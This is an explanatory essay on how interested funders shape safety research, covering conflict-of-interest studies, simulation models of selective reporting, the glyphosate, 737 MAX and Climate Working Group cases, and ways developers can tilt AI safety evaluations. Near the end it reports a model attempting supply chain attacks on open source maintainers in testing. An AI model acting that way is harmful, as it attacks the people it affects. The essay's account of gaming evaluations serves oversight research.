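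*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers from across natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg define every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but say that this need not be a problem in itself. Their measure probably misses many ties, since a professor with a company grant but no company job counts as independent. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts at its conferences.

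Industry ties often go undisclosed in social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

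The ties were concentrated in relatively few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company support and collaboration. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. That estimate is less reliable, because they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, and because a tie can be as slight as a single joint paper with a company employee.

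The same study comes closest to detecting an influence on content. Papers with industry ties were overrepresented in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms shape behaviour. This is consistent with companies preferring to fund questions about their users, but it doesn't show whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to people who already had those interests. The study leaves open whether industry ties affect findings within a topic and lists that as future work.

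Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for a similar tilt in AI safety. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help classify the papers and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. With credit divided among co-authors, companies wrote 8 papers on misinformation and universities 53, a proportionally wider gap than in their overall output (1,527 against 3,578).

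Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect what happens once people use their products, but their data support a milder claim. Papers on high-risk uses and harms after release made up 4% of the companies' output and only 6% of the universities'. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability (16% against 12%) and wrote nearly as many papers as the universities on hallucinations and other errors. The study sorts papers by topic, so it can't show whether company researchers reach more reassuring conclusions than academics who study the same risk. It also excludes the developers' system cards.

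### A test for developer-funded safety evaluations

None of these four technology studies tests whether AI safety evaluations reach more favourable conclusions when the developer pays for them. Medical researchers already have methods for testing this. Applied to AI, researchers would collect evaluations that test the same model version for the same danger, such as help with cyberattacks, and sort them by whether the funder was the developer, a government, or a charity with no stake in the company. Coders who did not know the funder would record the test result and the written conclusion separately, using a definition of "favourable" fixed in advance. If only the conclusions differed by funder, that would suggest a difference in how evaluators interpreted their results. If the results differed, that would suggest a difference in test design or in the choice of evaluators.

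Such a study would need many evaluations. Suppose 60% of independent evaluations were favourable and developer funding had the same effect as company sponsorship has on drug trials, raising the share to 76%. Researchers would need about 130 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if many of the evaluations covered the same few models. A smaller study that found no difference would be no more informative than the one on infant formula.

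Evaluators differ in their access to AI models, a complication that drug research mostly lacks. An evaluator working for the developer may get more time with a model, or a version without its safeguards, and so find more problems than an outsider could. Developer-funded work would then look tougher than it is, unless the researchers matched evaluators by access. They would also need a public register in which evaluators recorded each test before running it, because otherwise they wouldn't know about unpublished tests.

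Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers before and after they join a company. Applied to safety evaluators, this would help separate the effect of the money from developers' selection of people who already agreed with them, though someone whose views are changing might seek out a developer's money for that reason. A lottery would separate the two better. Developers could pay into a common fund, and its managers could randomly assign qualified evaluators either to work under contract to a developer or to receive the same fee and access from the fund. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference in the evaluators' conclusions would come from the contract.

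## Mathematical models of how selective funding misleads honest scientists

Comparisons of published studies can show that industry-funded research reaches different conclusions, but they rarely show why. Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to look for mechanisms. They can add a lobbyist or a funder to a simulated community of scientists, change nothing else, and observe what people come to believe. The simulated scientists always report their results honestly, so any extra error must come from how evidence or money reaches them.

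### Scientists choosing between two treatments

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) applied it to science. For example, doctors might choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think it is that the new treatment is better. In every round, doctors with a credence above 0.5 try the new treatment on some patients. The others use the old one, which provides no evidence about the new one. All the doctors share their results with the colleagues they are linked to and update their credences by Bayes' rule. The simulation ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is nearly certain that it is better.

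Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with odds. Suppose the new treatment succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (11/9)^(successes − failures)

A doctor with a credence of 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3. Six successes in ten trials multiply those odds by (11/9)², about 1.5, and raise the credence to 0.33.

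Even without outside interference, such a community can settle on the wrong answer. Zollman gives the example of four researchers whose credences that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two test the treatment, which is in fact better, and both get mildly discouraging results, as would happen 16% of the time. Once they share these results, all four credences fall below 0.5 and nobody tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard the other tester's result, her credence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

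In Zollman's simulations, scientists who each heard from only two neighbours worked out which of two options was better more often than scientists who all heard from one another, but they took much longer. Misleading results from bad luck stayed among neighbours, so somebody usually kept testing. Later work found that this advantage matters only when the two options are hard to tell apart, according to a review by Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*.

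### A propagandist who reports only real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds policymakers and a propagandist to the model. The policymakers start out sceptical, with credences below 0.5. They do no research and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. ExxonMobil's advertisement about the Sargasso Sea is a real example.

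The propagandist depends on a supply of honest studies that happened to come out wrong. How many there are depends mostly on their size. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, this is how often a study will make it look worse than its 50% rival:

| Trials per study | Studies with successes in fewer than half the trials |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 26% |
| 100 | About 13% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% |

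Suppose 20 scientists each run a ten-trial study. On average, they record 110 successes and 90 failures in total, and about five of the 20 studies point the wrong way. A policymaker with a credence of 0.25 who hears from ten of the scientists should raise it to about 0.71. If the propagandist also forwards the five misleading studies, the policymaker's credence falls to about 0.09, even though every result they received was accurate.

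If the scientists had spent the same 200 trials on two studies of 100, the propagandist would usually have had nothing to forward. A policymaker who listened to one of the two scientists would have reached about 0.64 given average evidence, even with the propagandist active. Weatherall and colleagues also found in simulations that dividing a fixed research budget among many small studies left policymakers badly misled, while concentrating it on a few large ones did not.

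The number of trials a study needs to be reliable depends on the size of the effect. If the new treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time, about 46% of thousand-trial studies would still wrongly suggest that it was worse than the old one.

Adding scientists can make matters worse. If 40 scientists run ten-trial studies and the policymaker still listens to only ten of them, the propagandist has about ten misleading studies to forward, and the policymaker's credence drops below 0.01. Listening to more scientists helps, but in the example with 20 scientists, the policymaker needs to hear directly from at least 16 to move towards the truth. The number is this high partly because the policymaker counts a study twice after hearing of it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Without double counting, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without double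 counting and found that the propagandist had less influence but the general pattern was the same.

When studies are small and the treatments are similar, a long scientific debate gives the propagandist more rounds in which to find misleading results. Policymakers therefore do better if scientists all communicate with one another and agree quickly. This conflicts with Zollman's finding that scientists themselves are more reliable when they communicate less.

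A propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only those that support its position. In this version of the model, more independent scientists always help policymakers, because the propagandist no longer uses their results. The propagandist's best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With money to test 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the roughly 450 failures, which would make the better treatment look as if it never worked. No journal would accept one-patient studies, but the propagandist still has an incentive to run small ones. Weatherall and colleagues think it is often cheaper and safer for an industry to share other people's misleading results than to produce its own.

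They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, as American broadcasters did under a federal fairness rule between 1949 and 1987. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but balanced reporting never did better than reporting two results picked at random, and policymakers often learned far more slowly from it.

### The same arithmetic for reassurance

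Selective funding can mislead at least as effectively when the studies are safety tests. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of completing a 50-trial test without a failure (0.99⁵⁰), but only about a 5% chance of completing a 300-trial test without one (0.99³⁰⁰).

Suppose 20 teams each run the 50-trial test and publish only if they see no failures. About 12 reports appear, covering 600 trials without a failure. A reader who pools them and doesn't know about the other eight tests would calculate, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 0.5% of the time, half the true rate. With 100 teams, the calculated limit drops to about 0.1%, so more testing makes the reader more confident in a less accurate figure.

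Teams don't have to coordinate to report results selectively. Each could decide separately that a clean result is worth announcing and that a failure needs more investigation first.

Longer tests help, but less than they do in the example of the two treatments. Someone who ran twenty 300-trial tests in private would have a 63% chance of getting at least one clean run to publish. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs roughly three divided by the failure rate, which is 300 trials for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. These figures assume that the trials are independent, since a tester would learn little more from 300 near-copies of one question than from the first.

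### Choosing the scientists instead of the results

In the simulations with a propagandist, the scientists reach the truth and the propagandist fools only the policymakers. That resembles the climate campaign, which left the IPCC's conclusions largely intact. A company that wants experts to declare its product safe has to change what the experts believe. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models how a company could do this.

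The modelling started from a medical disaster involving heart drugs. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea, but in 1979 he warned that the drugs could themselves endanger patients' lives. His group tested them by counting deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired an industry-organised conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should judge such drugs.

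Steadier heartbeats became the usual measure of success, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial counted deaths instead and found that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Morganroth had held the same views before he took the companies' money, and other industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

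The simulation has 20 scientists who compare a harmful drug with no treatment. The drug's true success rate is 45%, compared with 50% for no treatment. Each scientist uses a slightly different method, so some of them honestly measure a higher success rate for the drug. The company funds any scientist whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48%, and the money pays for extra trials. From time to time, a newcomer replaces one of the scientists and copies an existing scientist's method. Newcomers are more likely to copy scientists who run more trials.

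In the last step, funding produces consensus by influencing which methods newcomers learn. Unfunded scientists average about 75 trials per round. If half the community receives funding for 100 more each, the funded scientists average about 175, and a newcomer has a 70% chance of learning a method that the company likes. Even 20 extra trials each raise the chance to 56%, and the advantage grows as more scientists are replaced.

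Holman and Bruner found that company funding made the community much less likely to reach the right answer, and that more funding reduced the chance further. The effect disappeared when all the scientists used the same method, because the company then had no reason to favor one scientist over another. Diversity of methods reduced accuracy somewhat even without a company.

Larger studies don't solve this problem, because they reduce random error but don't correct a favoured method that measures the wrong thing. For example, finding steadier heartbeats in a thousand patients doesn't show how many of them will die.

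### How far to trust the models

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows in advance how favourable each scientist's method is. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real funder could know this, and suspected that the assumption was producing the result. They built a model in which the company starts without this knowledge, funds some of 100 scientists, and gradually learns from their findings whom to fund again. Contrary to their expectations, the company still disrupted the consensus, and could reverse it when methods were very diverse. To do this, the company had to keep experimenting by choosing scientists at random half the time. A company that committed too early to scientists who had looked promising by chance failed to exploit the community.

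Another objection is that real science rarely consists of repeating one experiment with two possible answers. Schöppl, in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025), modelled 30 scientists exchanging nine pieces of evidence that bear on a question in different ways. When a quarter of the scientists shared only misleading pieces, the community's average error roughly doubled for much of the simulation. A milder strategy, in which that quarter steered their research towards uninformative questions, also did damage. But the evidence was finite, so the honest scientists eventually found the rest of it and the harm faded.

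A propagandist's long-run success depends partly on whether misleading results run out. Climate scientists share one temperature record, which limits what a contrarian can select, although each year adds a little data. Testers can run a new batch of questions on an AI model whenever they like, and developers keep releasing new models, so the supply of results that mislead by chance is closer to unlimited.

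Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, came closest to modelling the climate dispute. They simulated 1,000 researchers who started with a belief in climate change of 1% and were given the real temperature record from 1950 to 2017. The mainstream scientists typically calculated trends over 15 or 30 years, while a contrarian minority used three years and interpreted the trends with a bias against warming. The contrarians delayed the point at which the mainstream scientists became confident that the climate was changing, but did not prevent it. Members of the public, who heard from both groups, remained ambivalent.

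The model's result resembles what happened to scientific and public opinion, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers built the contrarians' stubbornness into the model, and other causes could produce the same pattern. Lewandowsky and colleagues also suspect that contrarian arguments influenced real scientists, who published more than 200 papers on the supposed "pause" in warming after 1998. Some of those scientists may have studied the fluctuation simply because they found it interesting.

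Few studies test the models directly. Zollman reports that in several experiments, groups of people solving search problems sometimes did better when they shared less information, as the theory predicts. Those experiments tested the effect of communication and included no propagandist or self-interested funder. He adds that many of the field's large-scale predictions remain untested. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't show that the tobacco industry's campaign worked, and rely on historians' evidence for that. Medical research has found that company-sponsored trials are well conducted but still produce results more favourable to the sponsor. Industrial selection could explain this, but so could several other mechanisms.

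The simulated policymakers are also more naive than most real ones. They believe the propagandist as readily as a scientist, even after hundreds of reports that all favour one side. A more suspicious policymaker would discount such a source, but O'Connor and Weatherall found in related work that the wrong rule for discounting can leave a community permanently divided.

### Remedies and what they miss

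Weatherall and colleagues recommend fewer, larger studies. Funders could concentrate their grants, or scientists could combine their small studies before publishing, so that nobody can pick out the misleading ones. Universities would also have to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. However, fewer teams would be working independently, which is a problem if the large study uses a bad method.

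Full reporting would help even more with selective disclosure, but just knowing the number of studies is useful. In the earlier example, five of the 20 ten-trial studies made the new treatment look worse. If it were worse, about ten should have done so. A policymaker who knew that 20 studies existed could therefore treat the propagandist's five as evidence in the treatment's favour. Likewise, someone who knows that 12 of 20 fifty-trial safety runs were clean can calculate the correct failure rate of about 1% without seeing any of the failed runs. A register of tests, entered in advance, would supply the total number of runs.

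Some journals promise to publish a study whatever the results, if the researchers submit their plan before doing the analysis. That order is hard to enforce when a technology company owns the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the company could run the analysis privately and submit a plan only if it liked the results.

Neither remedy affects industrial selection. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, more independent funding made things worse when the independent agency rewarded productivity. Scientists with company money ran more trials, so they also won more public grants. Several industry-funded researchers in the heart-drug case also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The simulated community did much better if the agency ignored company-funded work when it judged applicants.

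To do that, an agency has to know which scientists have company money, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that it could, because researchers disclose their ties so poorly. They suggest funding scientists at random, usually after a basic quality check. In their simulations, a random funder alongside the company made the consensus harder to overturn, though not impossible. But that funder could support as many scientists as the company could, and few public agencies could support as many as a large industry can. A common fund that the companies pay into would come closer.

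Regulators could instead reduce the choice of methods. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann (2025) argues that the rules for bringing a drug to market already limit industry's influence by restricting which methods count. This follows from the models, in which a company gains nothing when everyone uses the same method. But the protection depends on how good the regulator's chosen method is. The drug companies understood this in the 1980s and put Morganroth in charge of the conference on how the FDA should test their drugs.

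## Case histories of reassurance shaped by interested parties

Real companies and governments have more options than simulated funders, which can only choose whom to pay and which results to pass on. Monsanto's staff worked on a safety review that carried three outside scientists' names. Boeing employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the regulator. The US energy secretary picked five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report in secret. In each case the message was that a product was safe or a harm was small.

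### Glyphosate: who wrote the review

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, is the world's most widely used herbicide. In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of its safety by Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup, as people then used it, "does not pose a health risk to humans". In the acknowledgements, they thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for "scientific support".

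The evidence that Monsanto did more than this comes from emails made public in 2017, during a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. In February 2015 the Monsanto scientist William Heydens was planning papers to counter an unfavourable judgement he expected from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reproduces his suggestion that the company save money by writing sections itself, while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens reminded his colleagues that they had handled the 2000 review the same way.

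Emails from 2000 fit his recollection. Lisa Drake, who worked on government affairs at Monsanto, praised seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors", according to The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). She expected the review to become the standard reference on glyphosate's safety. Monsanto planned to use the review to defend Roundup and distinguish it from generic versions.

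Neither email shows who wrote which paragraph. New York Medical College told the journal *Science* in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that Williams broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. The review's most active defender is Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto and for Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he said he would expect Monsanto employees to have drafted summaries of the studies. He added that the employees "probably should have been authors" if Heydens had described events accurately, but he wouldn't call it ghostwriting because the acknowledgements named them. That seems too generous, because few readers would guess from thanks for "scientific support" that the people thanked might have written much of the text.

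Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, a co-author of the ExxonMobil studies, asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Nobody seems to have asked before then. The editor, Martin van den Berg, retracted it that November. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), his main reasons were that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the article without credit, and that its authors had relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to rule out cancer, though other studies existed.

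Borgert and 65 co-authors want the decision reversed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error and that Monsanto could not have shared its competitors' confidential studies. They add that later reviewers who did see those studies reached similar conclusions. The point about access is reasonable. Some of the later reviews, however, raise the same doubts about authorship:

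- The Monsanto scientist David Saltmiras wrote in a 2015 memo that he "ghost wrote" a cancer review led by Helmut Greim. Bayer replies that the article openly listed Saltmiras as a co-author. Greim also signed Borgert's editorial.
- A set of expert-panel papers from 2016 carried a declaration that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. Krimsky and Gillam quote emails in which Heydens edited a draft.

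Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating Greim's review and a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. The authors stand by both reviews, and Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote his.

### Whether glyphosate is harmful

A company can ghostwrite a correct conclusion, so none of this determines whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", citing limited evidence from people and stronger evidence from laboratory animals. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan have concluded that it is safe at the doses people encounter. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the toxicologist Ian Shaw says that glyphosate probably can cause cancer,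 but that the residues in food are too small to matter and that farm workers face a significantly greater risk. He also objects to the review's statement that Roundup poses no risk, since a risk can be negligible without being zero.

The review's influence on regulators is also disputed. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the review in 2016 when it found glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer. After the retraction, a spokesman said the agency had "never relied on this specific article". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2017) had said that even proven ghostwriting would not change its assessment. Its experts had the original studies and raw data, knew of Monsanto's links to the authors, and had considered about 700 references on toxicity to mammals.

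EFSA's answer is persuasive, but the same question then applies to the original safety studies, most of which manufacturers also pay for. EFSA relies on certified, audited laboratories and checks each study itself. It had rejected several industry studies as deficient and had identified a concern about short-term effects that the companies had not raised.

Readers without the raw data had more reason to trust the review. *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Kaurov and Oreskes, Undark, 2025) reports that it was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. In 2011, according to the article, the Canadian Forest Service used the review to answer a question about cancer, calling such reviews the "most credible and reliable" sources.

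The harm to health depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer, which is unresolved. If the regulators are right, there may be almost none. The cost to the company is clearer. Juries have awarded plaintiffs billions of dollars, though their verdicts are not scientific findings, and AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* reports more than 67,000 lawsuits.

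### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, as "authorized representatives" did at Boeing. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX on 8 March 2017.

The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on readings from a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force a normally flying plane into a dive.

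Democratic staff in Congress spent 18 months investigating and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several things that Boeing knew and did not pass on:

- In 2013 Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
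- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not tell the FAA.

No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, but the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States for misleading the FAA. An FAA group had relied on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS" when it decided how much training pilots needed. Most pilots did not know the software existed.

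On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air plane gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An extra pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew landed safely. The captain did not record in the log how they had regained control. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failure set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

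The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's authorized representatives were also not independent enough of the company.

The House report blames "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Missing information could explain the original certification without capture, but it explains less well why the FAA let the plane keep flying in the months between the crashes, when it knew about MCAS. FAA managers had also overruled the agency's safety experts on other design questions at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

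The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the criminal case (Levin, 2021, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*). NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* puts the criminal penalty at $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families. The Justice Department later agreed to drop the charge in return for a further $1.1 billion in payments and investments, according to AP's *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*.

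Congress passed bipartisan reforms after the House investigation. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general still lists two as open. One of the two would update the rule on adding new technology to an existing aircraft model, which is how MCAS entered service. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, even after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, which were part of the process for returning the MAX to service.

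### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the US government convened a panel whose work supported a policy the administration wanted. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five had long argued that mainstream scientists overstate the risks of warming, and Koonin had been BP's chief scientist. The organiser, Travis Fisher, had come temporarily from the Cato Institute, a think tank that has received fossil-fuel money.

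The target was the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding", which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and gave the agency its basis for regulating them. On 29 July 2025, the Energy Department published the group's report and the EPA proposed repealing the finding. Chemnick (2025), in *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal*, explains that the EPA's main argument was legal. The agency also made an alternative argument, based almost entirely on the report, that the science was too weak.

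The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how US agencies assemble and use outside experts. It bars an agency from filling a committee with people who share one view, and it requires the agency to let the public follow the committee's work and comment on it. Wright's department met neither requirement, and the public didn't learn that the group existed until the report appeared.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August. The department first argued that the Act did not apply because the group had produced a "literature review", but dropped that claim in December. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the group "was a Federal Advisory Committee" and was not exempt, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports. The breach was procedural, and a lawful committee could have included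 all five authors if it also included people who disagreed with them.

The plaintiffs obtained more than 100,000 pages under a court order and began publishing them in January. Emails in DeSmog's *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal* show that Fisher told the group in April 2025 that the EPA would wait for its work and include it in the rule. They also show that Spencer hoped to supply enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to undermine the endangerment finding, so the report was meant to reassure people about warming by creating doubt about its dangers.

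The documents also show that the department's anonymous reviewers had two working days to review the draft, and that Fisher asked the authors to keep the page numbers unchanged because the EPA planned to cite the May version. Duffy (2026), in *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy*, counted 29 places where reviewers called the text "misleading", 20 of which the authors left unchanged. Duffy worked in the Biden White House and wrote for the blog of one of the plaintiffs, but the reviewers he quotes worked for the Energy Department or its laboratories. The authors also asked an AI tool to check the draft, and it flagged "cherry-picked references" to McKitrick's and Christy's own studies.

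Outside scientists criticized the report more harshly. Eighty-five of them assembled a 435-page rebuttal, and some said the report misrepresented their own papers. The National Academies' panel on event attribution was still at work in September 2025, when the Academies reaffirmed in a separate report that human emissions cause harm.

McKitrick told DeSmog that the group had "fully responded" to the internal reviewers, and that the lawsuit had prevented it from answering public comments or publishing a revised version. He said the group's task was to write a report for the Energy Department, and that it had no part in the EPA's rule. The group could have responded to the reviewers without accepting their criticisms, so his first claim is compatible with Duffy's count. His complaint about the lawsuit is fair for the months after publication, but the EPA had built its proposal on the report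 before outside critics could see it.

Spencer worried in another email that the group would "lose the war" if it gave every study equal weight, since its opponents had published far more and always would. Critics can read this as an admission that the evidence was against him, but any dissenter, right or wrong, might say the same, because the number of papers doesn't settle a scientific question.

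In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. It said it "is not relying on" the group's report, partly because of concerns commenters had raised. Discrediting the report did not save the finding, because the agency could proceed on its legal argument. But discrediting it did deprive the repeal of its scientific justification, and environmental lawyers told DeSmog that this could leave states and cities more room to regulate emissions themselves.

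### Common mechanisms

| | Glyphosate review | 737 MAX | Climate Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the judgement | Three outside scientists | The FAA | Five chosen researchers |
| Who had an interest in it | Monsanto | Boeing | An administration seeking repeal |
| What outsiders did not know | How much Monsanto's staff wrote | How MCAS could fail, and Boeing's test results | That the group existed |
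| What exposed it | Lawsuit over cancer | Two fatal crashes | Lawsuit over secrecy |
| Time until exposure | About 17 years | About 20 months, to the first crash | About six months, to the first emails |

Each of these reassurances depended on a name that readers or passengers had reason to trust, and on withholding information that would have weakened that trust. None required invented data. Monsanto and Boeing also had test data that outsiders lacked. Climate data are public, so the Energy Department had no such advantage and influenced the outcome mainly by choosing the authors.

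A Boeing employee saw the danger in MCAS two years before the first crash, and the Energy Department's reviewers marked misleading passages in a report before publication. In both cases, the people who received the warnings wanted the product or report finished and could set the warnings aside without telling anyone outside.

The Climate Working Group's records came out quickly, largely because a law already prohibited the group's secrecy. That law would also cover a panel of outside experts convened by a US agency to advise it on AI safety, but not a panel that a developer set up for itself. A developer that tests its own model before release is more like Boeing, because its staff may be the only people who know how the model failed.

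The cases differ in how well they fit the definition of manufactured reassurance, which requires more confidence than the evidence warrants. The MAX case clearly fits, and the Working Group's report does too if the National Academies are right about the science. For glyphosate, the evidence of hidden company involvement is strong, but experts still disagree about how much confidence in its safety is justified.

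Three cases chosen because something went wrong can't show how often interested parties shape reassurance. The inspector general noted that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record, and the agency had delegated work to manufacturers for much of that time. But the Monsanto emails became public only because people with cancer sued, and most safety reviews never face a lawsuit. Estimating the frequency would require a random sample of safety judgements, including those that turned out well, and access to the drafts and test records behind each one.

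## Who produces the evidence on AI safety, and where it can be tilted

Most of what the public knows about the safety of an advanced AI model comes from its developer. The developer decides which dangers to test for, builds or commissions the tests, sets the score that counts as dangerous, runs the model and writes the system card. Outsiders take part in some of these steps, mostly with the developer's permission.

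OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is a useful example because several outside groups also tested it. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI released it anyway, so the company was claiming that its safeguards were strong enough to contain a dangerous ability, not that the model was harmless.

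### From test to system card

| Step | Who usually decides | How the result could be made to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Developer | Leave out a danger on which the model does badly |
| Building the test | Developer, or a contractor it pays | Set tasks too hard for the model, or situations too mild to provoke misbehaviour |
| Setting the threshold | Developer | Put the danger level above the model's likely score, or move it later |
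| Running the model | Developer, and outsiders by agreement | Allow few attempts, little time or poor tools |
| Deciding what to publish | Developer, sometimes with a veto over outsiders | Withhold the bad runs |
| Writing the system card | Developer | Describe a mixed result by its best part, or publish late |

These are opportunities, and most of the cases below show only that a step is open to tilting.

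A developer can make a model look safer by not tracking a danger. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the severe risks the company tracks, and dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage rules instead. That may be sensible, but the framework no longer has a persuasion threshold that a model could cross.

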